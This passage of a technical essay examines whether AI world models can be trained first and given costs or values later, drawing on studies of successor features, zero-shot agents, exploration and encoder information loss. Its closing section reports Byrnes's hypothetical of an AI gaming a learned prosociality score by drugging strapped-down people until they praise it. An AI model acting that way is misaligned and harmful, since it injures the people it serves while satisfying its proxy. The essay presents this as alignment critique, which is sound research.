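The weights w appear only in the last formula, so if they change, the agent can keep ψ and recalculate the product. In the delivery robot example, the features are seconds and close passes, and there is no discount. A has successor features (10, 1) and B has (14, 0). The old weights (1, 0) give costs of 10 for A and 14 for B. The new weights (1, 6) give 10 × 1 + 1 × 6 = 16 for A and 14 × 1 + 0 × 6 = 14 for B, so the robot switches to B without retraining.

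LeCun's critic is similar, since it is also a weighted sum of several terms. If engineers trained each of the critic's terms to predict a different term of the intrinsic cost, they could reweight the predictions along with the cost. But his simplest training scheme uses only the total intrinsic cost, which doesn't show how much each term contributed.

An agent that has stored several policies can calculate, in each state, the value of every action under every policy and take the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that this does at least as well as the best stored policy, apart from an allowance for errors in the estimates. They tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms, where the agent collected some kinds of object and avoided others on its way to a goal. The rewards for the three kinds of object changed at random every 20,000 steps, creating 250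 tasks in all. The agent earned more than twice as much reward as one that reused its old policies in a simpler way, which earned about twice as much as an agent using ordinary Q-learning. All three agents kept learning during each task, so the advantage does not come entirely from recalculating values.

Successor features cannot help with a cost that no weighted sum of the features can express. If the delivery robot has stored only seconds and close passes, no choice of weights can penalise noise. The same limit applies to some rules about close passes, such as one that penalises only the second close pass on a trip. A route with one pass on every trip and a route with two passes on half its trips and none on the rest both average one pass per trip, so their stored features are the same, but only the latter route incurs the penalty.

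In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach four targets and found that it also improved at reaching eight others. However, the features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already provided for the test tasks. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, a 2018 follow-up, shows that performance guarantees are possible even for tasks whose reward no weighted sum of the features can reproduce. Such guarantees limit how badly the agent can do, but they don't give the robot a way to measure noise.

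The stored policies are a further limit, because they were good for earlier costs. Imagine a route C, through a back corridor, that takes 11 seconds and passes nobody. It would cost 11 under the new weights, less than either A or B. If the robot has learned only A and B, it will take B at a cost of 14, since recalculating can put the policies it knows in the right order but cannot add another. A planner with a good world model could find C. Barreto and colleagues put a bound on the reward an agent can lose by relying on old policies:

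loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest old w + ε)

Here φ_max is the length of the largest feature vector and ε is the error in the estimated values. A small correction to the weights is therefore fairly safe, but a large change may not be. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 200, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the new weights move away from the old ones.

### One agent for many rewards

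Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier proposed in 2021, reduce both problems by learning the features together with a continuous range of policies. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) tested them on zero-shot reinforcement learning in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* In this setting, the agent first learns without any reward. It is then given a reward function and has to act well with no more learning or planning.

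Each policy has a label z, a vector of d numbers. Training produces two networks, F and B, such that the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates how much the agent will visit state s′ in future, relative to how common s′ is in the training data, if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy z. Switching to a new reward takes three steps:

1. Calculate the new reward r(sᵢ) for a sample of n states.
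2. Multiply each state's vector B(sᵢ) by its reward and take the average, z = (1/n) Σ r(sᵢ)B(sᵢ).
3. In each state, take the action for which F(s, a, z)·z is largest, or let a policy network trained to approximate that choice produce it.

The same vector thus describes the reward and selects the policy for it. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that without this link, finding the best policy might take a computationally intensive search once the reward is known.

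If F and B were exact, the chosen policy would be optimal for every possible reward, but in a continuous world that would require vectors of infinite length. With finite vectors, the guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features in B. Longer vectors extend the guarantee to more rewards, but costs that fall outside it remain a problem. Touati and colleagues used vectors of 50 numbers for most tasks and 100 for a maze.

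The researchers tested the method on 13 tasks, including finding goals in the maze and making simulated bodies walk, run, jump or flip. The forward-backward and successor-feature agents all learned from recordings without rewards. For comparison, the researchers labelled the same recordings with the reward for one task at a time and trained a separate agent on each with TD3, a standard algorithm. The forward-backward agent reached 81 per cent of the TD3 agents' score on average, and 85 per cent with the best set of recordings. The best of the ten successor-feature methods reached 74 per cent.

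In the maze, successor features built on an agent's two coordinates could not solve the tasks, even though the coordinates specify exactly where it is. A weighted sum of two coordinates can reward going further north or east, but not being at one particular spot. A latent state can therefore contain all the relevant information and still be a poor basis for this kind of quick change.

Touati and colleagues also tried features learned by predicting the next latent state, much as a JEPA does, and got inconsistent results. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that these features are competitive with those from more complicated methods once training includes a term that stops them from collapsing. This is encouraging for LeCun's programme because it suggests that similar training could produce both the world model and the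 features needed to change policies quickly.

### Controlling a whole body

Researchers now call agents of this kind behavioural foundation models. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines one as an agent that learns from reward-free data in a fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. HILP, the competing method that evaded the chasing dot in the two-room experiment, is one of these models.

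Tirinzoni and colleagues built a much more ambitious one, Meta Motivo, for a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. They trained it for 30 million steps, more than eleven days of simulated movement, without specifying the later tasks. An extra term in the training objective kept its policies close to about 29 hours of recorded human motion. The team then tested it on 45 reward functions, 50 poses to reach and a set of motions to copy, and compared it with algorithms trained separately for each task. The table shows the average scores of the original model and a larger one, each as a share of the best separately trained algorithm's score.

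| Kind of task | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising a new reward | 61% | 72% |
| Reaching a pose | 48% | 67% |
| Copying an unfamiliar motion | 88% | 89% |

The original model took about 12 seconds for each reward task: 7 to calculate the rewards for sample states, 3 to find z, and 2 to run the policy for 300 steps. Giving the body a new objective therefore took about ten seconds, whereas a new specialist would have to be trained from scratch. The planner took half an hour for the same episode and scored about 18 per cent higher.

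The reward scores probably understate how useful the model is. Fifty people watched clips of Meta Motivo and the TD3 specialists and judged that the two succeeded about equally often at the reward tasks. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and TD3's in 4 per cent. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that the reward functions didn't specify much of the movement and that the human recordings supplied the missing detail.

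The preference for human-like movement came from the training objective, and changing the reward does not remove it. That preference is welcome here, but its persistence is a problem for anyone hoping to choose values late. In another system, whoever selected the recordings could build in a preference that a later designer did not want and could not find in the cost module.

Meta Motivo's range is also narrow. The model senses only its own body, so it cannot navigate a building or handle objects, and it does poorly at movements that are rare in the recordings, such as those on the ground. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that adding complex perception might make planning or further learning on each task necessary again. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends the algorithm to a system that can also adapt to a task with a little more experience. But *OMG* (2026), a paper on turning human commands into robot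 movement, notes that such models mainly supply basic movements close to the level of motor control. It is therefore much easier to add a reward for raising the left hand than one for looking after somebody.

### Training the reward after the world model

Dreamer 4 takes a different approach that requires some retraining. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). In the first phase, a world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the video from the players' actions, without rewards.

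In the second phase, the researchers added small output networks, or heads, to the world model. One predicts the players' actions for a given task and becomes the policy, and another predicts the reward. The labels for 20 tasks came from events already recorded in the game data. The researchers also updated the world model's own weights in this phase, and they kept training it on video prediction to preserve what it had learned.

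The third phase froze the main network and used imagined games to train the policy and a value head, which predicts later rewards as LeCun's critic predicts later costs. The finished agent then played 1,000 games of an hour each. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of them and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. The diamond rate is low, but finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 had never practised in the real game.

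Hafner and colleagues tried to keep the tasks from affecting the predictions. Information can flow from the world model to the task-specific parts, but never directly back. In the second phase, half the training clips showed players completing one of the tasks. They left these clips out of the video-prediction objective because training on them would have made the world model too optimistic. A world model trained mostly on successful attempts could learn to predict success too often, and a planner using it would then underestimate the risk of failure.

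A new objective for Dreamer 4 would need labelled examples, a new or extended reward head, and further training of the policy and value heads. If nobody had recorded the relevant events, as might be the case for a rule against harming animals, somebody would have to label them first. The network would not have to learn to predict the game from scratch, which is the most general part of the work. In the third phase, training the whole network instead of just the heads brought only small further gains. However, the network had already been adjusted for the same 20 tasks by then, so the experiment does not show how well training only the heads would work for a new task.

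## Whether a world model can be trained before its purpose is known

Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 to predict Minecraft before they gave it any tasks, but they knew from the start that it would play Minecraft. A laboratory that wants to choose values last may have to train a world model without knowing what it will be used for. The training data may then lack situations that matter to the cost chosen later, or the encoder may drop features of the data on which that cost depends.

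### Where the training data come from

LeCun writes that the quality of a world model will depend greatly on the variety of states, actions and results in its training data. Video easily supplies a good deal of variety, but only of things people chose to film. An agent that acts for itself produces its own data, which depends on what it was trying to do. For example, a delivery robot that has always minimised travel time might have driven route A hundreds of times and never tried the back corridor. If an engineer then adds a penalty for passing close to people and the back corridor becomes the best route, the world model has no data for predicting that trip.

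LeCun's remedy is a curiosity term in the intrinsic cost. The term lowers the agent's discomfort in new situations, so the agent seeks them out and collects more varied data. His agent therefore has a cost from the first day. This is less of a problem for choosing its purpose later than it may seem, because curiosity only has to make the agent explore the building, and the configurator can reduce the term's weight once deliveries start.

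Moving at random would be simpler, but it can be very slow. Suppose a robot must pick the correct one of two doors 20 times in a row to reach a storeroom, and every wrong choice leads back to the start. If it chooses at random, it needs about a million attempts (2²⁰) on average to get there once.

### The price of being ready for any reward

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data an agent needs to be ready for every possible reward. They studied a simple kind of world, with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and split learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts and records what happens but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from its records without acting again.

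Their algorithm works like this:

1. For each state and each time step, pretend that being in that state at that time earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. Use an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Pick policies at random from this collection, run them and record many episodes.
3. Estimate from the records how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.
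4. When the real reward arrives, plan with these estimates.

Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the resulting policies earn a total reward within ε of the best possible. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, even if an opponent chooses each one after seeing how the agent handled the last. In this kind of world, one can therefore learn first and choose the goal later.

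Exploring before the reward is known takes more data, however. Learning for one known reward requires on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Without the reward, the worst case requires at least on the order of S²AH²/ε², which is S times as many. This is roughly because an agent with a known reward needs only one number for each action, the average value of whatever follows it, while an agent preparing for every reward needs the separate probabilities of all S states that might follow. In a world with 1,000 states, exploration therefore takes about 1,000 times as many episodes. The extra data isn't worth collecting for somebody who will only ever use one reward, but it may be for somebody who expects to revise the reward repeatedly. Jin and colleagues point out that engineers commonly design rewards by trial and error, and that an ordinary algorithm would have to collect new data after each revision.

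A real office has too many states for these formulas to be used directly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about it make more than a million combinations. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases to worlds that a limited number of features can describe. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reports a bound for a method of this kind that grows with the cube of the number of features and does not depend on the number of states. However, the theory assumes a suitable set of features and does not address whether a world model learns one.

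Jin and colleagues also let the agent ignore any state that no policy could reach with more than a tiny probability, which matters for safety. Such states hardly affect the total when every reward lies between 0 and 1, but a designer may want one kind of accident to count 1,000 times as much as anything else. To fit that onto the same scale, she has to shrink all the other differences by a factor of 1,000, and she then needs an ε 1,000 times smaller to detect them. The main term of the bound grows with 1/ε², so the number of episodes grows a million-fold.

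### Curiosity in simulated rooms

Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, applied the same idea to learned world models that take images as input. They wanted a model that would serve any later reward in many versions of an environment, such as rooms of different sizes or terrain of different steepness. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less reward a policy trained in the world model earns than the best possible policy. Their theory gives a limit for every reward function at once:

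regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × E

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, and E, which lies between 0 and 1, is the model's average prediction error on the path of an explorer that looks for the worst errors it can find. A low E therefore guarantees low regret for any reward, which is useful to someone who wants to choose the reward later. In practice the limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying E is 39,600, while an agent that earns at most 1 per step can lose at most 100 in total. The formula therefore rules nothing out unless E is below about 0.0025.

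WAKER, the method Rigter and colleagues built on this theory, works better than one would expect from the formula alone. Several networks predict the next latent state, and where they disagree, the model has probably seen too little data. An exploration policy steers towards this disagreement, a form of curiosity. WAKER also favours practising in the versions of the environment where the networks disagree most. After training the world model, the researchers added rewards to the stored recordings, trained a small network to predict those rewards and then trained a policy entirely inside the world model.

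The table shows average scores in the worst 10 of 100 randomly chosen environments. The upper three tasks, which involve pushing coloured blocks into place, use a different scale from the lower three, in which simulated legged robots move over uneven ground.

| Later task | Random actions | Curiosity | Curiosity and WAKER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Sort blocks the other way round | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
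| Sort blocks with a car | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Walk | 224 | 749 | 818 |
| Flip | 850 | 936 | 955 |
| Hop | 10 | 279 | 342 |

Curiosity matters enormously for sorting and hopping but only slightly for flipping, which random movement already explores fairly well. The agent sorts the blocks about equally well into either arrangement, so the exploration did not favour either goal.

The researchers had still decided a good deal beforehand. They had chosen rooms with coloured blocks, and all the later tasks in those rooms involved moving blocks. An expert's guess about which data will matter can also be worse than a random choice. When the researchers let the agent practise only in the most complicated version of the block room, its sorting score fell to 0.24, well below that of an agent that practised in randomly chosen versions.

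### Exploring among people

None of the simulated robots could hurt anybody, but in a real building, a robot whose only cost is curiosity has no reason to avoid accidents and may even seek them out because they are novel. People are among the hardest things in an office to predict, so the robot would probably spend a lot of time near them. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues tries to reach every state it can, which in an office would include colliding with a visitor.

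Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) point out in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that an accurate world model has to learn from potentially unsafe states, but an agent can avoid all such states only if the hazards have already been identified. A laboratory whose robot explores among people therefore needs at least a rough guardrail before training starts. The training data will then lack the states that guardrail rules out, which are the ones where a better guardrail would later need good predictions.

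Learning from recordings avoids some of this. LeCun wants machines to learn as much as possible by observation because experiments in the real world are expensive and dangerous. Models can also learn about accidents from video. V-JEPA 2 learned the effects of actions from 62 hours of recordings in which a person controlled a robot arm. The operator's judgement served as a guardrail, and it also determined which actions were missing from the recordings.

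### What the encoder leaves out

Better exploration cannot help if the latent state cannot represent what the agent finds. Rigter and colleagues assume in their theory that the latent state keeps everything any reward might depend on, so that all remaining errors are prediction errors. This assumption is doubtful for a JEPA, which is designed to discard some information. Training pushes the encoder to keep information about the scene but also to produce a state that is easy to predict, and these aims conflict when a detail is hard to predict.

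LeCun intends the training to minimize information loss, and his examples of what a JEPA can ignore, roadside trees and pavement texture, are harmless. But he also writes that the architecture of the encoder and the predictor "implicitly" determines what the system leaves out. The system could therefore leave out pavement texture, or people, without any engineer deciding that they are unimportant.

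The consequence for a late choice of cost is strict. If the encoder turns two images x₁ and x₂ into the same latent state, then for every cost C that anyone could write,

C(Enc(x₁)) = C(Enc(x₂))

When two cases start from the same state, the world model makes the same predictions for both, so the planner chooses the same actions. Neither a more elaborate cost nor more training for the critic helps. Only information from elsewhere, such as a stored record of an earlier image that showed the difference, could distinguish the two cases.

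If the delivery robot's encoder drops the person beside route A, an image of the person and an image of an empty corridor produce the same latent state. The engineer wants to add 6 to the cost for a close pass, but the new term must add the same amount whether or not the person is there. If it adds 6, A costs 16 and the robot always takes B, even when there is nobody to avoid. If it adds nothing, the robot always takes A. If the person is there on half of all trips, the best compromise is to add 3. A then costs 13 and B costs 14, so the robot always takes A and drives past the person on half of its trips, for an average cost of 13. With an encoder that kept the person, the robot would take B when the person was there and A otherwise, for an average cost of 12.

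The same encoder caused no mistakes under the old cost, which counted only seconds. The robot always took A, which was the right choice. Engineers who tested the world model thoroughly on its old job would therefore find nothing wrong.

Two latent states will rarely be exactly equal, so the person may leave a faint trace that a cost could detect in principle. But the trace is of little use if it is smaller than the world model's usual prediction error. LeCun's hierarchy adds another difficulty, because its upper levels make longer forecasts by dropping more detail. A planner at the top could compare two routes across town using a representation that omits pedestrians. Its guardrail could not count them, and the planner would already have chosen the route by the time a lower level detected them.

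### Saying in advance what matters

LeCun recognises that a JEPA might keep the wrong details, and his paper briefly suggests a way to bias it towards "information relevant to a class of tasks". Engineers can attach prediction heads, small networks that estimate particular variables from the predicted latent state. If a head is trained to estimate the distance to the nearest person, its error stays high unless the encoder and the predictor preserve that information.

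LeCun writes that such variables should be easy to derive from the data and "known to be relevant to the task". Distances are easy to derive because a depth camera can measure them, but a person's comfort is not. Engineers can only know which variables are relevant if they have some idea of the purpose before the world model is finished. LeCun's remedy for information that training would otherwise discard therefore conflicts with leaving the purpose open.

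It does not force them to choose the values, though. A hospital could include heads for people's positions, body temperature, breathing and movement without deciding how much any of these should count, or even whether a high reading is good or bad. It would be choosing which quantities its later costs could refer to. Tamassia and colleagues require the same kind of early choice when they fix the symbols and leave the reward open. The list of what to keep can be long, and people who disagree about values may still agree on it, but it fails when a later cost depends on something nobody thought to list.

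LeCun also says that only a small part of the perceived state of the world is relevant to any given task, and that the configurator prepares the perception module to extract that part. If the encoder has already learned to recognise people and the configurator only has to direct attention to them, this preparation can happen long after training. But if the perception module has to learn from nursing tasks what matters in nursing, somebody must supply those tasks first. LeCun leaves open how the configurator would learn, so either reading is possible.

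Preparing perception for the task could also undermine the guardrails. People matter to a fast delivery only when they are in the way, so a configurator that prepared the encoder for speed alone might remove the information that a guardrail against passing people too closely needs. The latent state would have to keep the features that guardrails need during every task, which requires a list of those features too.

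### A pan of wax

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when a safety rule depends on something the latent state represents badly. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let it get hotter than 72°C. The arm has an ordinary colour camera and an infrared camera that registers heat. The colour camera gives some indication of the temperature, because by 72°C some of the wax has often visibly melted.

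The team recorded 180 sequences in which a person moved the pan up and down by remote control, and used the infrared images to label moments of overheating automatically. They trained one world model on colour images alone and another on both colour and infrared images. For each model they then trained a safety filter of the same general type as AnySafe's, which overrides an action when it predicts the action will lead to a violation. The default action was to leave the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time to prevent overheating.

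The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used both cameras, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 when it used only the colour camera. The safety rule and the labels were correct in both cases, but the world model trained on colour images was prone to false alarms. In one recorded sequence, it wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. Such predictions give a filter that relies on them little basis for lifting the pan.

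Kim and colleagues also propose a way to discover the problem before anyone switches on the hotplate. They train a simple classifier to judge from the encoded image whether the wax is safe, and use its errors to estimate the mutual information between the image X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about safety before seeing the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing I by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes. This share was 22 per cent for the colour image, 80 per cent for the infrared image and 85 per cent for both together. Plain accuracy makes the colour camera look much better, at 87 per cent against 97. But its accuracy drops to 63 per cent when safe and unsafe images count equally, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

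Their remedy is close to LeCun's prediction heads. They trained a third world model that receives only colour images but must also predict the infrared images, so the robot can later work without an infrared camera. The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The model had become much better at predicting how lifting the pan affects overheating, but a single colour image still contained little information about the current temperature (the share was 15 per cent). The filter therefore timed the lift poorly, acting earlier than necessary on average and at quite variable temperatures.

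The study is good evidence that a world model's training targets help determine which safety rules it can later support. Somebody had to know that heat would matter and fit an infrared camera for the recordings. The study is less direct evidence about encoders that discard information, because a colour camera hardly registers temperature. Choosing the sensors is a decision about purpose that comes before any decision about the encoder.

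More sensors do not always solve the problem either. *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a study of robots with thermal cameras, reports that heat images help a robot tell a real object from its reflection, since an ordinary mirror does not reproduce the object's heat. But when a cold bottle is close to the temperature of its surroundings, the robot locates it less reliably in the dark, even with the thermal camera.

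Kim and colleagues found a related failure with a robot that pours from an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice, and must not spill any. A colour camera can detect a spill once it has happened, so the latent state then contains the information needed to compute the cost. But before a spill, the image does not show whether the bottle contains rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model trained on colour images predicted a less than 20 per cent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake once.

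Here the team left the world model as it was and made the controller more cautious, choosing the threshold for intervention from the recorded spills. Both versions then spilled in 14 per cent of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, which is harmless, the robot with the touch sensor completed the pouring movement in 60 per cent of trials and the other in only 18 per cent. So engineers can partly make up for missing information after training, but the robot then often fails to complete safe tasks.

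### Training with the reward in view

Many researchers let the reward shape the world model from the beginning, whereas a late choice of values requires training the model without it. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games with a model that predicted rewards, the value of positions and good moves, but did not have to predict what the board or screen would look like. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues named the underlying principle value equivalence. Two models are value equivalent if they lead to the same calculations of value for the policies and value functions under consideration, however much they differ otherwise.

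For the delivery robot with its old cost, a value-equivalent model could be tiny. It would need the number of seconds to the destination from each point in the building, and it could leave out people unless they slowed the robot down. The model would be perfect for that cost but useless for a penalty on passing close to people.

Latyshev and colleagues' system, SPOWL, applies the principle to safety. It learns a task reward and a separate cost for safety violations alongside its world model. The training error has terms for predicting the next latent state, the immediate reward and cost, and the long-run totals of both, but none for reconstructing the sensor data. This design is meant to make the model accurate where accuracy matters for the task. Latyshev and colleagues report near-zero violations in a range of simulated control tasks and better results than rival methods. But they had to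 define a violation before training. If a safety team later discovered another hazard, SPOWL's training would not have required the latent state to represent it.

Such designs address a weakness of separate training. In *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, a survey of the field, Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) credit the modular approach with letting engineers design, check and replace each part independently, but warn that a world model trained on its own may predict futures that look plausible and don't help in choosing actions. The systems they survey increasingly learn to predict and act within a single model. If that trend continues, many future robots will not have the separate world model needed to add a cost later.

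Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from tailoring in *CausalDreamer*. They started from an existing world model whose image encoder had learned only to reconstruct video frames. They kept the encoder fixed and trained additional networks to sort its features into four groups, according to whether the agent can control them and whether they help predict the reward. Then they trained the model's predictor further on the sorted features. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the average rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six variants of familiar tasks with a new background, object or maze. In four new environments, neither the original model nor the tailored one did meaningfully better than random actions.

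These gains are modest, and both models score far below the expert. CausalDreamer did worse than the original model on all three variants with a changed maze, and Jha and colleagues ran no significance tests. The comparison is also a poor test of reward-free training, because the original predictor had already learned to predict rewards. A version given the same amount of further training without the sorting scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, so the sorting probably helped, although that score comes from half as many trials.

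Jha and colleagues tailored the features to the reward after the encoder was finished, which matters more than their scores to somebody who wants to choose values late. The tailoring took only about 212 hours of GPU time. It sorted the features into four groups without deleting any. When they changed only the background of a scene, between 74 and 79 per cent of the resulting change in the features fell into the groups meant to be irrelevant to the reward. The method trains the four groups to jointly reproduce the encoder's original output, so a later cost that did concern the background would still have information about it to use.

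Some earlier methods discard information the agent may need. According to Jha and colleagues, one of them, Denoised MDPs, keeps only information that is both relevant to the reward and under the agent's control. It would therefore discard information about a person standing beside route A, whom the robot doesn't control. Later theoretical work showed that an agent also needs information about things it can't control if the reward depends on them.

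### Whether a large model would keep enough

One reply is that these worries come from small models with narrow training. A model trained to predict a million hours of varied video cannot discard much, because almost everything people care about affects what happens next. Somebody standing in a corridor will move, speak or block the way, so an encoder that left people out would predict corridors badly. LeCun similarly argues that a system could learn about depth because depth is the simplest explanation of how a view changes when the camera moves, and could then learn about solid objects and the difference between living and lifeless things. V-JEPA 2 gives the reply some support, since Assran and colleagues trained its encoder on internet video and then used it, unchanged, to control robot arms.

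This argument is persuasive for things that visibly change the next few seconds, but weaker for things that matter to people and leave little trace in a short clip. For example, whether a patient has agreed to a treatment may not change how the next minute looks. The training data also has to be very varied before it helps with unexpected situations. The world model that Jha and colleagues started from was trained on 427 hours of video in ten domains, and it still failed in new environments. Its developers attribute its false predictions mainly to gaps in the data.

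A good test would use the largest finished world model available, with its weights fixed. People who had no part in training it would name quantities that might matter to some future user, such as whether a floor is wet or how hot a pan is, and make recordings that include an independent measurement of each. The mutual-information estimate of Kim and colleagues would then give the share of the uncertainty about each quantity that the latent state removes. A low share would need further checking, because a simple classifier can miss a quantity that is present in a complicated form.

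For comparison, the testers would train a large network to estimate each quantity directly from the raw images. If that network succeeds where the latent state fails, the encoder has dropped the information. If both fail, the camera probably never recorded it, and more video from the same kind of camera will not help. The testers would also need to check predicted states, since the rice experiment shows that a model can detect a failure without being able to predict it.

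Repeating this with models trained on more and more video would show whether the losses shrink towards zero or stop at some level. The wax and rice experiments cannot settle this, because Kim and colleagues trained on only 180 and 650 recordings and chose both tasks so that something would be hard to observe. If the losses shrank for nearly every quantity outsiders could think of, a laboratory could reasonably train first and draw up its list of concerns later. If they persisted for even a few important quantities, the laboratory would have to identify those before training or be prepared to retrain the encoder.

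## Writing values in terms of what the model has learned

Suppose the encoder has kept everything a later cost might need, so that a scene with somebody in pain and a scene with somebody at ease produce different latent states. The designer still has to write a function that is high for the scene with pain and low for the other. She has only a list of numbers to work with, 192 of them in LeWorldModel. None of them is labeled, and the fact she cares about may be spread across all of them.

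### Sensors, examples and labels

The easiest terms to write are those for which a sensor measures the relevant quantity. For a low battery, the cost could be 5 whenever the charge is below 20 per cent. The planner uses a prediction of the charge at the end of a plan, so engineers also have to train the world model to make that prediction, but the sensor's readings provide all the correct answers needed for training.

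A designer can also show the system an example of the desired state and use the distance to it as the cost, as the goal-picture experiments did. This suits a job with one right arrangement, such as putting a cup on a shelf, but it does not suit joy. The distance to a picture of a smiling woman grows when she puts on a coat or a smiling man takes her place, though neither change means there is less joy.

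Otherwise, the system has to learn the term from labels. People give each image xᵢ in a collection a score yᵢ, and an engineer fits a small network g, the cost head, that predicts the scores from the latent states. A common method is to choose the g that minimises

Σ (g(Enc(xᵢ)) − yᵢ)²

Because the encoder stays fixed, this takes far less computing than training a world model. The planner can then apply g to predicted states as well.

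Sensors can supply most of the terms in LeCun's list that concern the robot's own body, and an engineer can compute curiosity from the world model's prediction errors. The social terms all need a cost head. Seeking company needs a network that recognises people, enjoying praise needs one that recognises praise, and empathy needs one that recognises joy and pain. A button for people to press when they are pleased with the robot would turn praise into a sensor reading, but the cost would then be low whenever someone pressed it, whatever their reason.

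Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the proposal, gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost should register. A programmer can write a formula for excessive force. For a rule against hurting people, "hard-wired" would instead mean a trained network whose weights are fixed, and what it counted as hurting would depend on the training examples and the people who labelled them. LeCun contrasts safety by design with safety by fine-tuning, but his design needs a component trained on human judgements for the social terms of the cost.

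*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which explains the mathematics behind the proposal, suggests that social values could instead go in the critic, where changes would model the influence of culture, norms and other people. However, the critic only predicts future intrinsic cost. A robot with a cost head for praise could learn not to interrupt meetings if interruptions had usually led to less praise. The norm would still depend on that cost head, and the critic might forecast no cost for interrupting people who never complain.

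### Cost heads for drawers and lights

Cost heads can work well when the labels are easy to get. Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, trained a world model on six hours of recordings in which a person moved a robot arm by remote control without a set task. They then froze the model and, for each task, trained a small success classifier to predict from the latent state whether the task was complete. They took the labels from 100 demonstrations of each task, marking states after completion as successes and a sample of the other states as failures.

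The team used the classifiers to improve a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations. They trained a small extra network inside the world model to steer this policy, rewarding it for every step at which the classifier labelled the task complete. On the real arm, success rates started at 50 to 55 per cent and rose by 40 percentage points for opening a drawer, 20 for moving a slider and 30 for switching on a light. These figures are rough because each task had only 20 trials, but they show that engineers can add a useful cost head to a finished world model.

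In a simulation with eight tasks, the team also used the classifiers to choose among candidate actions at run time, a method closer to LeCun's planner. This raised average success only from 63.7 to 65.1 per cent, while training the extra network on each task with the same classifiers raised it to 79.8 per cent. Tharwat and colleagues attribute the difference to the run-time method being limited to actions that the original policy proposed.

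With another world model, A2World, the team took the reward from the simulator instead of fitting a reward model, because A2World had never been trained on their target tasks and predicted them poorly. They tested its accuracy by training policies to imitate either real demonstrations or A2World's predicted versions of the same demonstrations. Policies trained on the real demonstrations succeeded in 74.9 per cent of trials, and those trained on the predicted ones succeeded in 19.6 per cent. A cost head can score every real state correctly and still mislead a planner if the world model predicts the wrong states.

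A demonstration of opening a drawer needs almost no human labeling, because the task is over when the drawer is open. Caring for a patient has no such endpoint, so somebody has to judge how well the care is going.

### The Prosociality Score Model

LeCun describes the social terms in a few phrases. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give brain-like AI good motives, tried to spell out what they would involve in practice in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He offers this reconstruction as a guess:

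1. Record video and sound from the robot while it does anything at all, such as flailing about at random.
2. Pay people to score the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether the robot is in company, whether somebody is praising it, and whether somebody is in pain.
3. Combine the answers into a weighted average in which pain counts negatively.
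4. Train a network to predict this average from any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost, next to terms such as hunger and curiosity.

Byrnes calls the frozen network the Prosociality Score Model. He imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin until, in their delirium, they thank it for continuing. The AI is in the company of people and interacting with them, and they are joyful, full of praise and free of pain.

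If all five questions have a weight of 1, this ward scores 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39. A doctor who honestly tells a patient bad news might score 10 for interaction, 1 for joy, 10 for company and 1 for praise, minus 6 for pain, for a total of 16. Changing the weights would not let anything score higher than the ward, as long as pain counts negatively and the rest positively, because the ward has the best possible answer to every question. A sixth question, such as whether people are free to leave, would rule out this ward, but somebody would have to think of it, and the answer may not be visible in a video frame.

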